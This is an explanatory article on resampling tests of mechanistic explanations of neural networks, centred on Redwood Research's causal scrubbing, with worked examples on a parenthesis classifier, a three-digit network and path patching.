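# Resampling tests of mechanistic explanations of neural networks

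## What a resampling test checks

A resampling test measures how well an explanation of a neural network's inner workings matches what the network does. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces some of the numbers it computes internally with numbers from a run on another input, and checks whether the output is still what the explanation predicts. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode.

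*Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines a network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The string "(())" is balanced. The string "())(" has two parentheses of each kind but is unbalanced, because its third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The paper claims that one part of the network, head 2.1, checks that the nesting depth (the number of parentheses open at a given point) never falls below zero. It claims that two other parts, heads 1.0 and 2.0, check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. This explanation is plausible, but the network's almost perfect accuracy is only weak evidence for it, since many other internal arrangements would give the same answers. A further test is needed to find out how accurate the claim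 about head 2.1 is.

In both "(())" and "()()", the depth never falls below zero. If later parts of the network use only the result of that check from head 2.1, the head's output on the second string should work just as well when the network processes the first. The researcher swaps in that output, looks at the classification, and repeats this for many pairs of strings. If the network starts to make mistakes, the head's output carried information that the claim left out.

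### Networks, activations and loss

A neural network is a chain of computations on lists of numbers. Each step multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next step. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the set of numbers that a part of the network outputs for a particular input. For example, head 2.1 uses the same weights for every string but has a different activation for each one.

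Researchers represent the whole network as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them between nodes. A node can be as large as a layer or as small as a single neuron.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that a network is a closed and controlled system, in which an experimenter can observe and alter everything. A scientist who studies an economy or a brain cannot do this. The hard part is finding a description that is much simpler than the raw arithmetic and still gets the causes right.

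An explanation also needs a behaviour to explain. In this literature, a behaviour is a measured quantity, usually an average over a dataset, which is a collection of inputs, often with their correct answers. The most common choice is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. One standard version, log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The choice of dataset matters as much as the choice of measure. For example, a researcher studying how a language model continues repeated phrases can keep only texts in which the word pair AB has occurred and A has just appeared again, and then ask why the model predicts B.

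### The parts of a transformer

The parenthesis classifier is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Most of this research uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

An embedding step first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position in the text separately. A final step turns the vector at a position into scores for the possible next tokens or, in a classifier, for the possible classes.

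The layers pass information through the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. The usual formula for such a layer stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and her co-authors show that this is equal to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. The contribution of head 2.1 (head 1 of layer 2, counting from zero) is therefore a separate term in a sum, and an experimenter running a resampling test can replace that term without changing the others.

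Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at each position j it can read, and converts the results into positive weights A(i, j) that add up to one. It then sums the values at those positions, weighted by A(i, j), and multiplies the result by another matrix to get its output at position i. The queries and keys therefore determine how much the head takes from each position, while the information itself comes from the values.

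For example, in the sequence AB...A, an induction head, which is an attention head that continues repeated patterns, can form its query from the final A. The key at B encodes that the previous token was A, so the query and key match, and the value at B carries the identity of B forward as the prediction. An explanation of this head can make separate claims about the query, key and value, and an experimenter can test each claim separately.

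### Swapping activations between inputs treated as alike

Any claim about what a part of a network computes sorts the possible inputs into groups. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example of a node that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If it does, 4 is equivalent to 10 at this node, but not to 7. While the network processes 4, an experimenter can replace the node's activation with the one it has on 10, and the output should not change.

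In this example 4 is the reference input, the one whose correct answer still counts, and 10 is the source input, which supplies the replacement. The replacement itself is a resampling ablation. ("Ablation" is a term from surgery for the removal of tissue; here it covers any experiment that takes out or overwrites part of a network.)

Two inputs may be alike at one part of a network and different at another. Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether at least one of these conditions is true. Node C and the third number play no role. The reference input is (5, 6, 7) and the source input is (8, 0, 4).

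| Node | Claimed computation | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | Second number above 3 | yes | no | no |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | – | yes, from any input |
| D | At least one of the two above 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The activation of A may well differ between these two inputs, since one has 5 where the other has 8. Under the explanation, this difference doesn't affect the behaviour. A resampling test can therefore check the explanation without anyone having to work out how the network encodes "greater than 3" in numbers. However, the test checks only how the inputs are grouped. A node that computed "the first number is at most 3" would sort the inputs into the same two groups and pass the same swaps.

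Researchers can also look for a property in the activations without changing them, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from an activation. But information can be present in an activation without affecting the output. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts studied BERT, a language model, after further training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "elms" in one and "trees" in the other, and the researchers wanted to know where BERT stored the relation between the two words. Their probes could predict the relation well at 34 of the 36 locations they examined, which barely narrowed the search and left open whether BERT used the information at any of the 34. In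 their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which one piece of information could not affect the output, and a probe still detected it.

### An unchanged output or a stated change

The swaps described so far should all leave the output unchanged. An explanation can also predict that a swap will change the output, and how. Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y at some internal location, L1, and then adds z.

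Suppose we run the network on the reference input (1, 2, 3), where the correct answer is 6, and replace the activation at L1 with the one from a run on the source input (4, 5, 6), where x + y is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input. If the source input were instead (2, 1, 9), where x + y is 3 as in the reference input, the output should stay at 6 despite the 9 in third place.

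The same two predictions apply to BERT, though the setting is less tidy. The swap should not change the verdict if the source sentences have the same word relation as the reference sentences, and should reverse it if they have the opposite relation.

In an interchange intervention, a researcher makes the same swap in the network and in the explanation, then compares the two outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes in its account of causal scrubbing that resampling ablations of the kind in the table, where the two inputs agree at the node in question, are a special case. Usage is not settled, and "activation patching" often means much the same thing.

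An unchanged output is rather weak evidence on its own, because a part that has no influence on the output will pass under any label. An output of exactly 12 is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident. Predicting no change requires only the groups, but to predict the 12, the researcher needs an explanation complete enough to compute an answer for a mixture of two inputs, and for many real behaviours nobody has one.

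Causal scrubbing, the fullest form of the test, uses only predictions that a swap will change nothing, and compensates for their weakness by making many swaps in the same run. Head 2.1 receives its activation from a matching string, while the parts that supposedly do not matter receive theirs from strings drawn at random. If information about nesting depth travelled through one of those parts, the random swap would destroy it and raise the loss.

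### From single ablations to causal scrubbing

Researchers were overwriting activations well before they had a general method for doing so. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, describes the two usual procedures. Zero ablation sets a part's activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a set of inputs. Researchers then checked that removing a part they thought important made the network perform worse, or that removing one they thought unimportant left its performance unchanged.

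Each team designed its own checks. Nanda and Lieberum studied a network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). When they zero-ablated the frequencies that the network supposedly used, the loss rose greatly, but zero-ablating random other frequencies had no effect. A group at Anthropic removed induction heads from language models and found that the models became worse at learning from their context. Another group studied how the language model GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence. They mean-ablated everything outside their proposed circuit, the parts of the model they believed produced the behaviour.

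These experiments were sensible, but they mostly show which parts matter. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, another write-up of the Redwood team's work, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, says that ablations suit claims about a component's importance much better than claims about what information it processes. If removing head 2.1 ruins the classifier, the head matters, but it may be doing something other than checking the nesting depth.

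Interchange interventions address that second kind of claim. Geiger, Richardson and Potts used them on BERT in 2020, but conceded that the method had no formal grounding yet. The 2021 paper grounded it in the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. It also laid out a general procedure: write the explanation as a causal model, search the network for places that might correspond to the model's variables, and test each match by swapping.

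Redwood Research approached the problem through ablation. In December 2022 it complained that evaluating an interpretability result still required a deep understanding of the particular case and the researcher's own judgement, which would not scale to larger models or larger teams. Its method, causal scrubbing, derives the swaps mechanically from a formal statement of the explanation, so no one has to design the experiment by hand.

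The method did not become routine. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the post, wrote in a later comment that there had been little follow-up. He guessed that this was because the method is moderately annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad. Another commenter replied with several examples of its use on toy models. The field did not settle on another standard either. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal interpretability, still found that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations.

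Causal scrubbing has lasted better as a standard for judging explanations than as a method in regular use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested their circuits with mean ablation. They acknowledged that the circuits were "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing" and wrote that full confidence would ultimately require some variant of that method. Meanwhile, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls tests that overwrite activations the backbone of the field. It also lists choices that researchers often leave unstated but that can change a test's result: what replaces the activation, which measure scores the output, and which inputs serve as the reference distribution.

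## Stating the explanation so that it can be tested

In causal scrubbing, the researcher has to write down the behaviour and its explanation in a fixed form before making any swaps. Redwood Research starts from a dataset D and a function f that turns each item of D into a number. The behaviour is the average of f over the dataset, written as the expectation E[f(x)], where x is a random item of D.

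An explanation of why a network has a low loss needs an f that contains both the network and the loss function. Each item of D is an input with its correct label, and f runs the network on the input and scores the output against the label. The method treats the network and the scoring code the same way, as Redwood Research notes in an appendix, so it can also be used to explain other averages. For example, researchers studying curve detectors in a vision network can explain a correlation between how strongly a neuron responds and whether a curve in the image is close to a certain angle.

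How much an explanation has to cover depends on the dataset D. For example, induction heads continue exact repeats, but after the pair AB they also lead the network to predict something like B after tokens that resemble A. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice of D determines whether an explanation has to account for this second behavior.

### The two graphs and the map between them

A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c). G is a computational graph of the network and its scoring step, and it must give exactly the same result as f on every item of D. The interpretation I is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The correspondence c assigns a node of G to each node of I.

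The map c must be injective, so it never sends two nodes of I to the same node of G. It must also preserve edges, so if I has an edge from m to n, then G must have an edge from c(m) to c(n). An explanation therefore cannot include a connection that the network lacks. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c maps the input node of I to the input node of G and the output node of I to the output node of G. Both graphs accept the same inputs.

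The three-number network from the previous section can serve as an example once we specify its inputs. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are independent digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 equally likely inputs. The label is true if x1 or x2 (or both) is above 3, so it is true for 840 inputs and false for 160. The behaviour is the average log loss.

In G, nodes A and B each receive all three digits, node C receives x3, and node D combines the outputs of A, B and C into the network's answer. The output node scores this answer against the label. In I, node A′ computes whether x1 is above 3, B′ computes whether x2 is above 3, and D′ computes whether at least one of them is. These are the computations claimed for A, B and D, and the map c takes A′ to A, B′ to B and D′ to D.

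The hypothesis has no C′ and no edge from x2 or x3 to A′. These omissions are also part of the hypothesis, and mean that neither C nor anything that A picks up from x2 or x3 matters for the behaviour.

The interpretation doesn't have to give the right answers. If the labels used a threshold of 4 and the interpretation kept its threshold of 3, the interpretation would give "true" on the input (4, 0, 0), but the label would be "false". The hypothesis would then predict that the network gets that input wrong.

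### Equivalence classes

The map c only pairs up nodes. It doesn't specify what numbers A outputs when the value of A′ is "yes". Redwood Research tests a claim about how each node groups the inputs, which is weaker than the intuitive claim that A's activation represents the value of A′. Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class at a node of I if the node has the same value on both.

| Node of G | Matching node of I | Equivalence classes |
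|---|---|---|
| A | A′ | 600 inputs with x1 above 3; 400 without |
| B | B′ | 600 inputs with x2 above 3; 400 without |
| C | none | all 1,000 inputs together |
| D | D′ | 840 inputs with at least one above 3; 160 without |

If the hypothesis is right, the members of a class are interchangeable at the matching node of G. A researcher can treat node C the same way by adding a node C′ to the interpretation and giving it the same value on every input. All 1,000 inputs then form a single class, so any of them can supply C's activation.

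Redwood considers this weaker claim sufficient for a meaningful test, but concedes that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, such as one that replaces "above 3" with "at most 3". The classes also depend on the dataset. If D contained only inputs in which x1 equals x2, "x1 is above 3" and "x2 is above 3" would sort them into the same classes, and no swap within D could show which of the two A checks.

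### Rewriting the network's graph

The graph given by a network's architecture rarely has one node for each step of an explanation. Redwood therefore lets researchers replace that graph with any other that gives the same output on every input, a condition called extensional equality.

One common rewrite splits a sum into its terms. Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can give each interesting attention head its own node and put everything else in a node for "other terms", as in the hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier. The node for a head in layer 2 also contains everything the head uses from layers 0 and 1, so G may have very few nodes even though the network has many parts. The output of an attention layer is also a sum, with one term for each position it reads, and a hypothesis can single out the term for the previous token.

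Another rewrite copies a node of G. Because c is injective, one node of G cannot correspond to two nodes of I, which is a problem when later parts of the network use the same output in different ways. For example, if G has separate copies of an earlier layer's output for an attention head's query, key and value, a hypothesis can keep the edge to the key and drop the edge to the value. One of the published hypotheses about induction does this.

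The opposite problem arises when several parts of the network compute one feature together. The researcher can merge them into a single node of G, so that their activations always come from the same source input, or copy the node in I, so that each part can receive its activation from a different source input with the same value of the feature. Copying the node makes a stronger claim, because it implies that the parts' activations don't need to match in any other respect.

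A feature may also occupy only some directions in an activation vector. The researcher then writes the vector as its projection onto those directions plus a remainder, and proposes that only the projection carries the feature.

The most flexible rewrite uses the identity a = b + (a − b), where a is the real activation and b = φ(x) is the researcher's prediction of it from the input x. This splits the node into two, φ(x) and the error a(x) − φ(x). The hypothesis is then that only φ(x) matters, so the error can be replaced with its value on any other input.

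Suppose that A outputs a single number, and that φ(x) is 1 if x1 is above 3 and 0 otherwise. On (5, 6, 7), A outputs 1.2, so the error is 0.2. On (2, 9, 1), it outputs −0.1, so the error is −0.1. An experimenter who runs the network on the first input but uses the error from the second passes 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to D instead of 1.2. D should work equally well with either number if φ is a good prediction. Otherwise, the errors contain information that D uses, and moving them between inputs makes D work less well.

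This version of the hypothesis does commit the researcher to an encoding. Suppose A actually outputs 0 when x1 is above 3 and 1 otherwise. The equivalence classes are the same as before, so A would still pass the ordinary swaps. But the error is now −1 when x1 is above 3 and +1 otherwise. Adding an error from the second group of inputs to a prediction for the first gives 1 + 1 = 2, which A never outputs.

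Redwood Research recommends the rewrite especially for hypotheses about scalar quantities, and considers resampling the error more informative than setting it to zero. The parts can also be multiplied instead of added. In the comments on the main post, a team member explains that if an MLP's output equals the product of two functions, a hypothesis can treat each factor separately, although Redwood had not yet needed to do this.

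### One neuron that carries two features

Networks can represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated features, so no simple label fits it. The appendix to the Redwood post shows how a rewrite can deal with this in a model with one neuron.

The model receives two independent features, u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its target is y = au² + bv², where the task fixes a and b. Its output is ŷ = (pu + qv)² + e, where training chooses the weights p and q, and the loss is (y − ŷ)². In some cases, for instance when a and b are similar and both features are usually zero, the best values of p and q are both nonzero, so the neuron carries u and v at once. Expanding the square gives

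ŷ = p²u² + q²v² + 2pquv + e.

The first two terms each depend on one feature, and the third, 2pquv, is interference between the two features. Under the hypothesis, the first two terms explain the model's performance and the interference is unexplained error. The experimenter therefore replaces the interference with its value on another input chosen at random.

As a numerical example, let each feature be 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. Set a, b, p and q to 1 and e to 0. The target is then u² + v² and the output is (u + v)². If at least one feature is zero, the output equals the target. Both are nonzero with probability 1/16, and the output is then 8 too high or too low, for a loss of 64. The average loss is 64/16 = 4.

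After the swap, 1 input in 16 on average still receives an interference term of 8 or −8, so the average loss is still 4, but the errors fall on different inputs. The same holds for other weights, because the interference has mean zero and, with u and v independent, is uncorrelated with the rest of the model's error.

Redwood argues that the rewrite could have failed the test, even though anyone can split a quantity into a part they understand and a remainder. If another part of the model compensated for the interference, the test would take the interference from a different input but still compute the compensation from the original one, and the loss would rise. The loss did not change, which is evidence that the model does not compensate for the interference.

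However, this strategy requires the researcher to have already found the separate features, because the test only checks a proposed decomposition. It also makes the explanation as large as the network would be if each feature had its own components.

### Specificity

Two hypotheses can describe the same overall calculation at different levels of detail. In the digit example, a researcher could drop A′ and B′ and keep only D′, which computes directly whether x1 or x2 is above 3. This hypothesis is less specific than the original and permits far fewer swaps.

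Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true". Under the one-node hypothesis, the activations of A, B and C must all come from the same source input, which can be any of the 840 inputs with that answer. Under the detailed hypothesis, they can come from three different inputs, provided that x1 is above 3 in A's source or x2 is above 3 in B's. There are 840,000 such pairs of sources for A and B, and C's activation can come from any of the 1,000 inputs, which gives 840 million combinations. Most of them mix activations that never occur together in a normal run.

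The one-node hypothesis can't fail the test. Its classes are the same as the labels, so each swap replaces an input with another that has the same label. Over the whole dataset, this only reshuffles the inputs within each label, so the average loss stays the same for any network, even one that guesses at random.

Other empty hypotheses pass too. If every node of I holds a copy of the whole input, and I leaves out no node or edge of G, then no two different inputs agree at any node and there is nothing to swap. Rewriting f can also produce an empty hypothesis that passes. Redwood Research points out that a lookup table of f's outputs is a legitimate rewrite of f, and that if the network performs perfectly, so is a function that always returns zero. Causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, so researchers have to judge separately whether it is worth having.

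*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a less contrived example, from a study that applied the method to small artificial graphs whose workings the researchers knew. One graph took two digits from 1 to 9 and computed whether 1 divided by the first was less than 1 divided by the second. The hypothesis had a single node that checked whether the first digit was greater than the second, and it passed with a loss of zero. It correctly describes how the graph's output depends on its inputs, but a reader could easily conclude that the graph compares the digits directly, when it compares their reciprocals.

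The same study shows how intermediate nodes help. Another graph added four digits from left to right, and the researchers tested all 24 possible orders. The final sum is the same in every case, but the partial sums differ. The correct order had a loss of zero, as did the order with the first two digits exchanged, since their sum is the same either way. For the other orders, the loss grew with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. (Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.) According to a comment on the study, a hypothesis that spelled out the steps of one sorting algorithm would likewise fail on a network that used another.

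Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but do not define "specific". A causal scrubbing score therefore means little without examining the graphs behind it. Examining them is particularly important if the network will receive new kinds of input, because two mechanisms that agree on all of D may behave quite differently on other inputs.

### Features that vary continuously

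The equivalence classes require exact equality, which suits yes-or-no features and small whole numbers. But if a node is claimed to encode an image's average brightness, measured to many decimal places, hardly any two images in the dataset will match exactly, and nearly every image will be alone in its class. The experimenter then has no other image to resample from that class, so the claim about brightness goes untested.

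The natural solution is to swap activations between images of nearly equal brightness, but causal scrubbing allows swaps only when the brightness is exactly equal. Redwood Research admits that this strictness is inconsistent with accepting hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately, as researchers do in practice. Rounding the brightness to a few levels would create larger classes, but it would also change the hypothesis, since differences within a level would then have to be irrelevant.

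Redwood proposed a generalised version in which the hypothesis specifies a probability for each swap, and these need not be equal. A source image of almost the same brightness could then be likely, and a much darker one very unlikely. These hypotheses also form a continuous space, so gradient descent could be used to search it. The team had worked with this version only a little, and some conceptual problems remained. For example, there are several ways to combine two hypotheses, and it was not clear which is the most principled.

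A researcher who can predict the activation from the brightness can partly avoid the problem within the original method. The identity a = b + (a − b) splits the activation a into the prediction b and the error a − b. The researcher keeps the prediction for the reference image and swaps only the error, which can come from an image of any brightness.

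## Running the test by recursive resampling

Once a researcher has written an explanation as two graphs and a map, an algorithm can work out which swaps to make. Redwood Research treats the hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist". The algorithm may make any swap the hypothesis does not rule out, and it makes as many as it can in every run.

It works backwards from the network's output towards its inputs. The parents of a node are the nodes whose outputs it receives directly. A parent in G is important if the interpretation I contains a matching node and a matching edge. All other parents are unimportant. The steps are as follows:

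1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset D. Start at the output node, with the reference input as the current input.
2. Draw another input at random from D and run the network on it as usual. Use the activations from this run for all unimportant parents of the current node.
3. For each important parent, look up the value that its matching node in I has on the current input. Draw a source input at random from all the inputs in D that give the same value.
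4. Move to that parent, make its source input the current input, and compute its activation by going through steps 2 to 5 again. If the parent is an input node, just read its value from the source input.
5. When all parents of a node have their activations, compute the node's own output from them and pass it on.
6. The output node gives one value of f. Go back to step 1, repeat many times and average the results.

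This average is the scrubbed expectation, written E_scrubbed(h, D) for a hypothesis h. If h is accurate, the scrubbed expectation should be close to the ordinary average E[f(x)]. Redwood uses the gap between them as a rough measure of faithfulness.

A parent usually passes on a different activation from the one it would have in a normal run on its source input, because its own parents have also received replacements. *Causal Abstraction* gives a general definition of these recursive interchange interventions, which use the results of some swaps as the values for others. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that causal scrubbing swaps activations both inside and outside the proposed circuit.

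### One run on the digit network

In the digit example, A′ checks whether x1 is above 3, B′ checks whether x2 is above 3, and D′ checks whether at least one of them is. The table shows the draws in one possible run.

| Node | What the new input must match | Inputs to choose from | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | nothing (this is the reference input) | 1,000 | (5, 6, 7) |
| D | D′ is "yes" on (5, 6, 7) | 840 | (2, 9, 1) |
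| A | A′ is "no" on (2, 9, 1) | 400 | (1, 4, 8) |
| B | B′ is "yes" on (2, 9, 1) | 600 | (3, 7, 5) |
| C | nothing | 1,000 | (6, 2, 5) |

A receives a source input whose first digit is 1, even though the first digit of the reference input is above 3. This is correct because step 3 compares each source with the current input, which is (2, 9, 1) by the time the algorithm reaches A. That input only had to share the answer "true" with the reference input. Since A and B both have to agree with (2, 9, 1), at least one of them will still detect a digit above 3.

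The recursion then continues inside A and B. According to the hypothesis, A uses only x1, so the algorithm keeps the 1 from A's source and takes x2 and x3 from another random input. If that input is (7, 0, 3), A runs on (1, 0, 3). In the same way, B keeps the 7 from its source and might run on (8, 7, 2).

The network's answer therefore depends on digits from five inputs: two for A, two for B and one for C. A sixth input, the reference, supplies the label. The input (2, 9, 1) only determines what the sources for A and B must have in common and supplies no digits. If the network works as the hypothesis describes, A outputs "no", B outputs "yes", and D outputs "true", which matches the reference label. The network's answer then also matches the reference label in every other run, so the scrubbed model is as accurate as the original.

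### A false hypothesis

Suppose the network works this way and always gives the right answer, but a researcher proposes that only A matters. The interpretation then has no node for B or C, and D′ copies A′. The calculation is simplest with accuracy instead of log loss as the behaviour.

The first digit of D's source must now be on the same side of the threshold as the reference input's, and the first digit of A's source must be on the same side as D's. A's activation is therefore always correct for the reference input. B and C are unimportant parents of D, so their activations come from a random input. The scrubbed model outputs "true" if the activation of A or B indicates a digit above 3.

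| Reference input | Share of inputs | Correct answer | How often the scrubbed model is right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 above 3 | 60% | true | 100% | 60.0% |
| Only x2 above 3 | 24% | true | 60% | 14.4% |
| Neither above 3 | 16% | false | 40% | 6.4% |

The total is 80.8%, which we can also calculate more directly. When x1 is at most 3, the right answer depends only on x2, and the random B agrees with the real B with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.808.

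The original network scores 100%. If the researcher had proposed that nothing in the network matters, D's activation would come from a random input. The answer and the label would then agree only when both happened to be true or both happened to be false, with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.731. The hypothesis about A therefore does better than no explanation, but most of the difference between 73.1% and 100% remains unexplained. (Loss recovered puts such results on a scale between a baseline and the original model.)

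On its own, the interpretation outputs "true" exactly when x1 is above 3, which would be right on 76% of inputs. The scrubbed model is right more often because its B still outputs "yes" 60% of the time, and most labels are "true". The test measures the network's behaviour after the swaps, so its result can differ from the accuracy of the simplified algorithm in I.

Suppose the researcher identifies the right computations but assigns them to the wrong nodes, claiming that A checks x2 and B checks x1. The algorithm then preserves x2 in the input to A and randomizes x1, the only digit that A uses. It does the reverse at B. Both nodes therefore receive random values for the digits they use, and the accuracy falls to 73.1%, the same as under the hypothesis that nothing matters. A test that checked only which nodes are important would have accepted this hypothesis, since A and B are important and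 C is not.

Researchers estimate these percentages from a limited number of runs. With 1,000 independent runs, an accuracy of 80.8% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 73.1%. Distinguishing two hypotheses whose accuracies differ by half a percentage point would require many more runs.

### The treeified graph

When a network uses the same activation in several places, the experimenter may need to replace it in one place and keep it in another. Redwood describes these replacements with a treeified graph, in which every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input. Replacing a node's activation with the one from another input is then the same as replacing every copy of the input that leads into that node.

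Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give an example with two layers, f0 and f1, and a residual stream. The network computes

G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x), where A(x) = f0(x) + x.

Four paths lead from the input to the output: through both layers, through only f0, through only f1, or through neither. Writing out the formula in full and giving each occurrence of x its own number gives the treeified version:

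G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

If all four copies are equal, this gives the same result as the original network. To test whether f1 uses what f0 computes, the experimenter replaces only x3.

For example, let f0 double its input, and let f1 output 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Since f0 always produces an even number, it can't affect the output of f1. On the input 3, A is 6 + 3 = 9, and the network outputs 1 + 9 = 10. If the experimenter sets x3 to 8 and leaves the other copies at 3, f1 receives 16 + 3 = 19, which is also odd, so the output stays at 10. Overwriting f0's activation everywhere would have changed the output to 1 + 19 = 20, because f0 also contributes directly to the output, and this change would have counted against a correct hypothesis.

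Causal scrubbing follows one path at a time and recomputes a node whenever a new path reaches it, so it never has to build the tree. A node can therefore have several different activations within one run. In the example, f0 passes 16 to f1 and 6 to the final sum.

A run can therefore use many inputs. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier combines up to 51: four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, one for each of the 42 sequence positions that feed into head 2.1, and one for everything else. The test is demanding because a wrong claim anywhere in the hypothesis can damage the output, but the final average alone doesn't show which claim was wrong.

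### Drawing unimportant inputs together or separately

Several parts of a network may be unimportant under a hypothesis that doesn't specify whether their replacement activations should come from the same input. Redwood's appendix gives an example with two important nodes, V and Z. V has two unimportant parents, R and S, and Z has two other unimportant parents, X and Y. The experimenter could take all four activations from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or draw a separate input for each.

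Redwood Research considers all of these reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. A researcher may not have thought about the question when coming up with the explanation, but has to answer it before running the algorithm.

Suppose, for example, that R outputs the third digit of the input, S outputs the same digit with a minus sign, and V adds the two. In a normal run the sum is always zero. If both replacements come from (2, 9, 1), the sum is still 1 − 1 = 0. If R's comes from (2, 9, 1) and S's from (6, 2, 5), the sum is 1 − 5 = −4, which never normally occurs. The behaviour may well suffer, even though the usual sum carries no information about the input. Drawing the replacements separately therefore also tests the claim that R and S do not need to match.

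Separate draws make a hypothesis more specific because they permit strictly more swaps. Redwood adds that they sometimes make it easier to work out which correlations remain between the inputs. But separate draws don't always make the test harder to pass, and they can make a hypothesis look better than it is, because independent errors partly cancel.

By default, causal scrubbing draws one input for all of a node's unimportant parents, and it draws again for each new node. In the example, R and S share one input, and X and Y share another. In the false hypothesis about the digit network, B and C share an input because both feed into D.

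Redwood gives two reasons for not sampling every unimportant activation separately. First, the result would depend on how the researcher happened to draw the graph. An attention layer with twelve heads can be one node or twelve, and the network computes the same thing either way, but one graph would require one sample and the other twelve. Second, separate sampling would test a stronger claim than researchers usually mean to make. They expect the network to need inputs that are "somewhat reasonable" and keep some of their usual correlations, even if nobody knows which ones matter. If separate sampling were the default, they would immediately have to add claims about which activations belong together.

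Path patching, the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, tests claims about which paths matter, but not about what those paths compute. By default it uses a single random input for all unimportant paths, so R, S, X and Y would all share that input. Path patching and causal scrubbing can therefore give different results even when the experimenters agree about which parts are unimportant.

A researcher who wants something other than the default can specify the choice in the graphs, by merging X and Y into one node of G or keeping them separate. If she merges them, she also has to merge everything upstream of them, so that only one path leads from the input to the new node. Once she has added constant nodes like C′ and their edges to I, every node and edge of G has a counterpart in I, and it is clear which activations share an input.

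### The maximum-entropy result

The algorithm is meant to randomize everything that a hypothesis leaves free, and Redwood proves that it does so in one precise sense. The proof uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is. The entropy H, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random digit has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

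Take a treeified hypothesis in which every node and edge of the network's graph has a counterpart in the interpretation. If the tree contains n copies of the input, each run of causal scrubbing chooses n inputs (d1, …, dn), possibly all different. Let Q be the probability distribution of these choices. For a node u of the interpretation, let in_u(d1, …, dn) be the list of values that u receives from its parents. Redwood's results are then:

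- Lemma 1: for every node u, in_u(d1, …, dn) has the same distribution under Q as in_u(x, …, x) has when x is a single random item of D.
- Theorem 2: of all distributions over (d1, …, dn) that satisfy Lemma 1, Q has the highest entropy.

Each node of the interpretation still receives the usual combinations of values at their usual frequencies, and the n inputs are otherwise as unrelated as possible.

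We can check this on a smaller dataset in which x1 always equals x2. Here A′ and B′ always have the same value, and Lemma 1 implies that they still do in a scrubbed run. If D's source is (7, 7, 2), both must be "yes". But A's source might be (5, 5, 1) and B's source (9, 9, 4), so A receives a 5 and B receives a 9, although they would receive the same digit in a normal run. The hypothesis uses only whether each digit is above 3, so the algorithm preserves agreement on that but not the equality of the digits.

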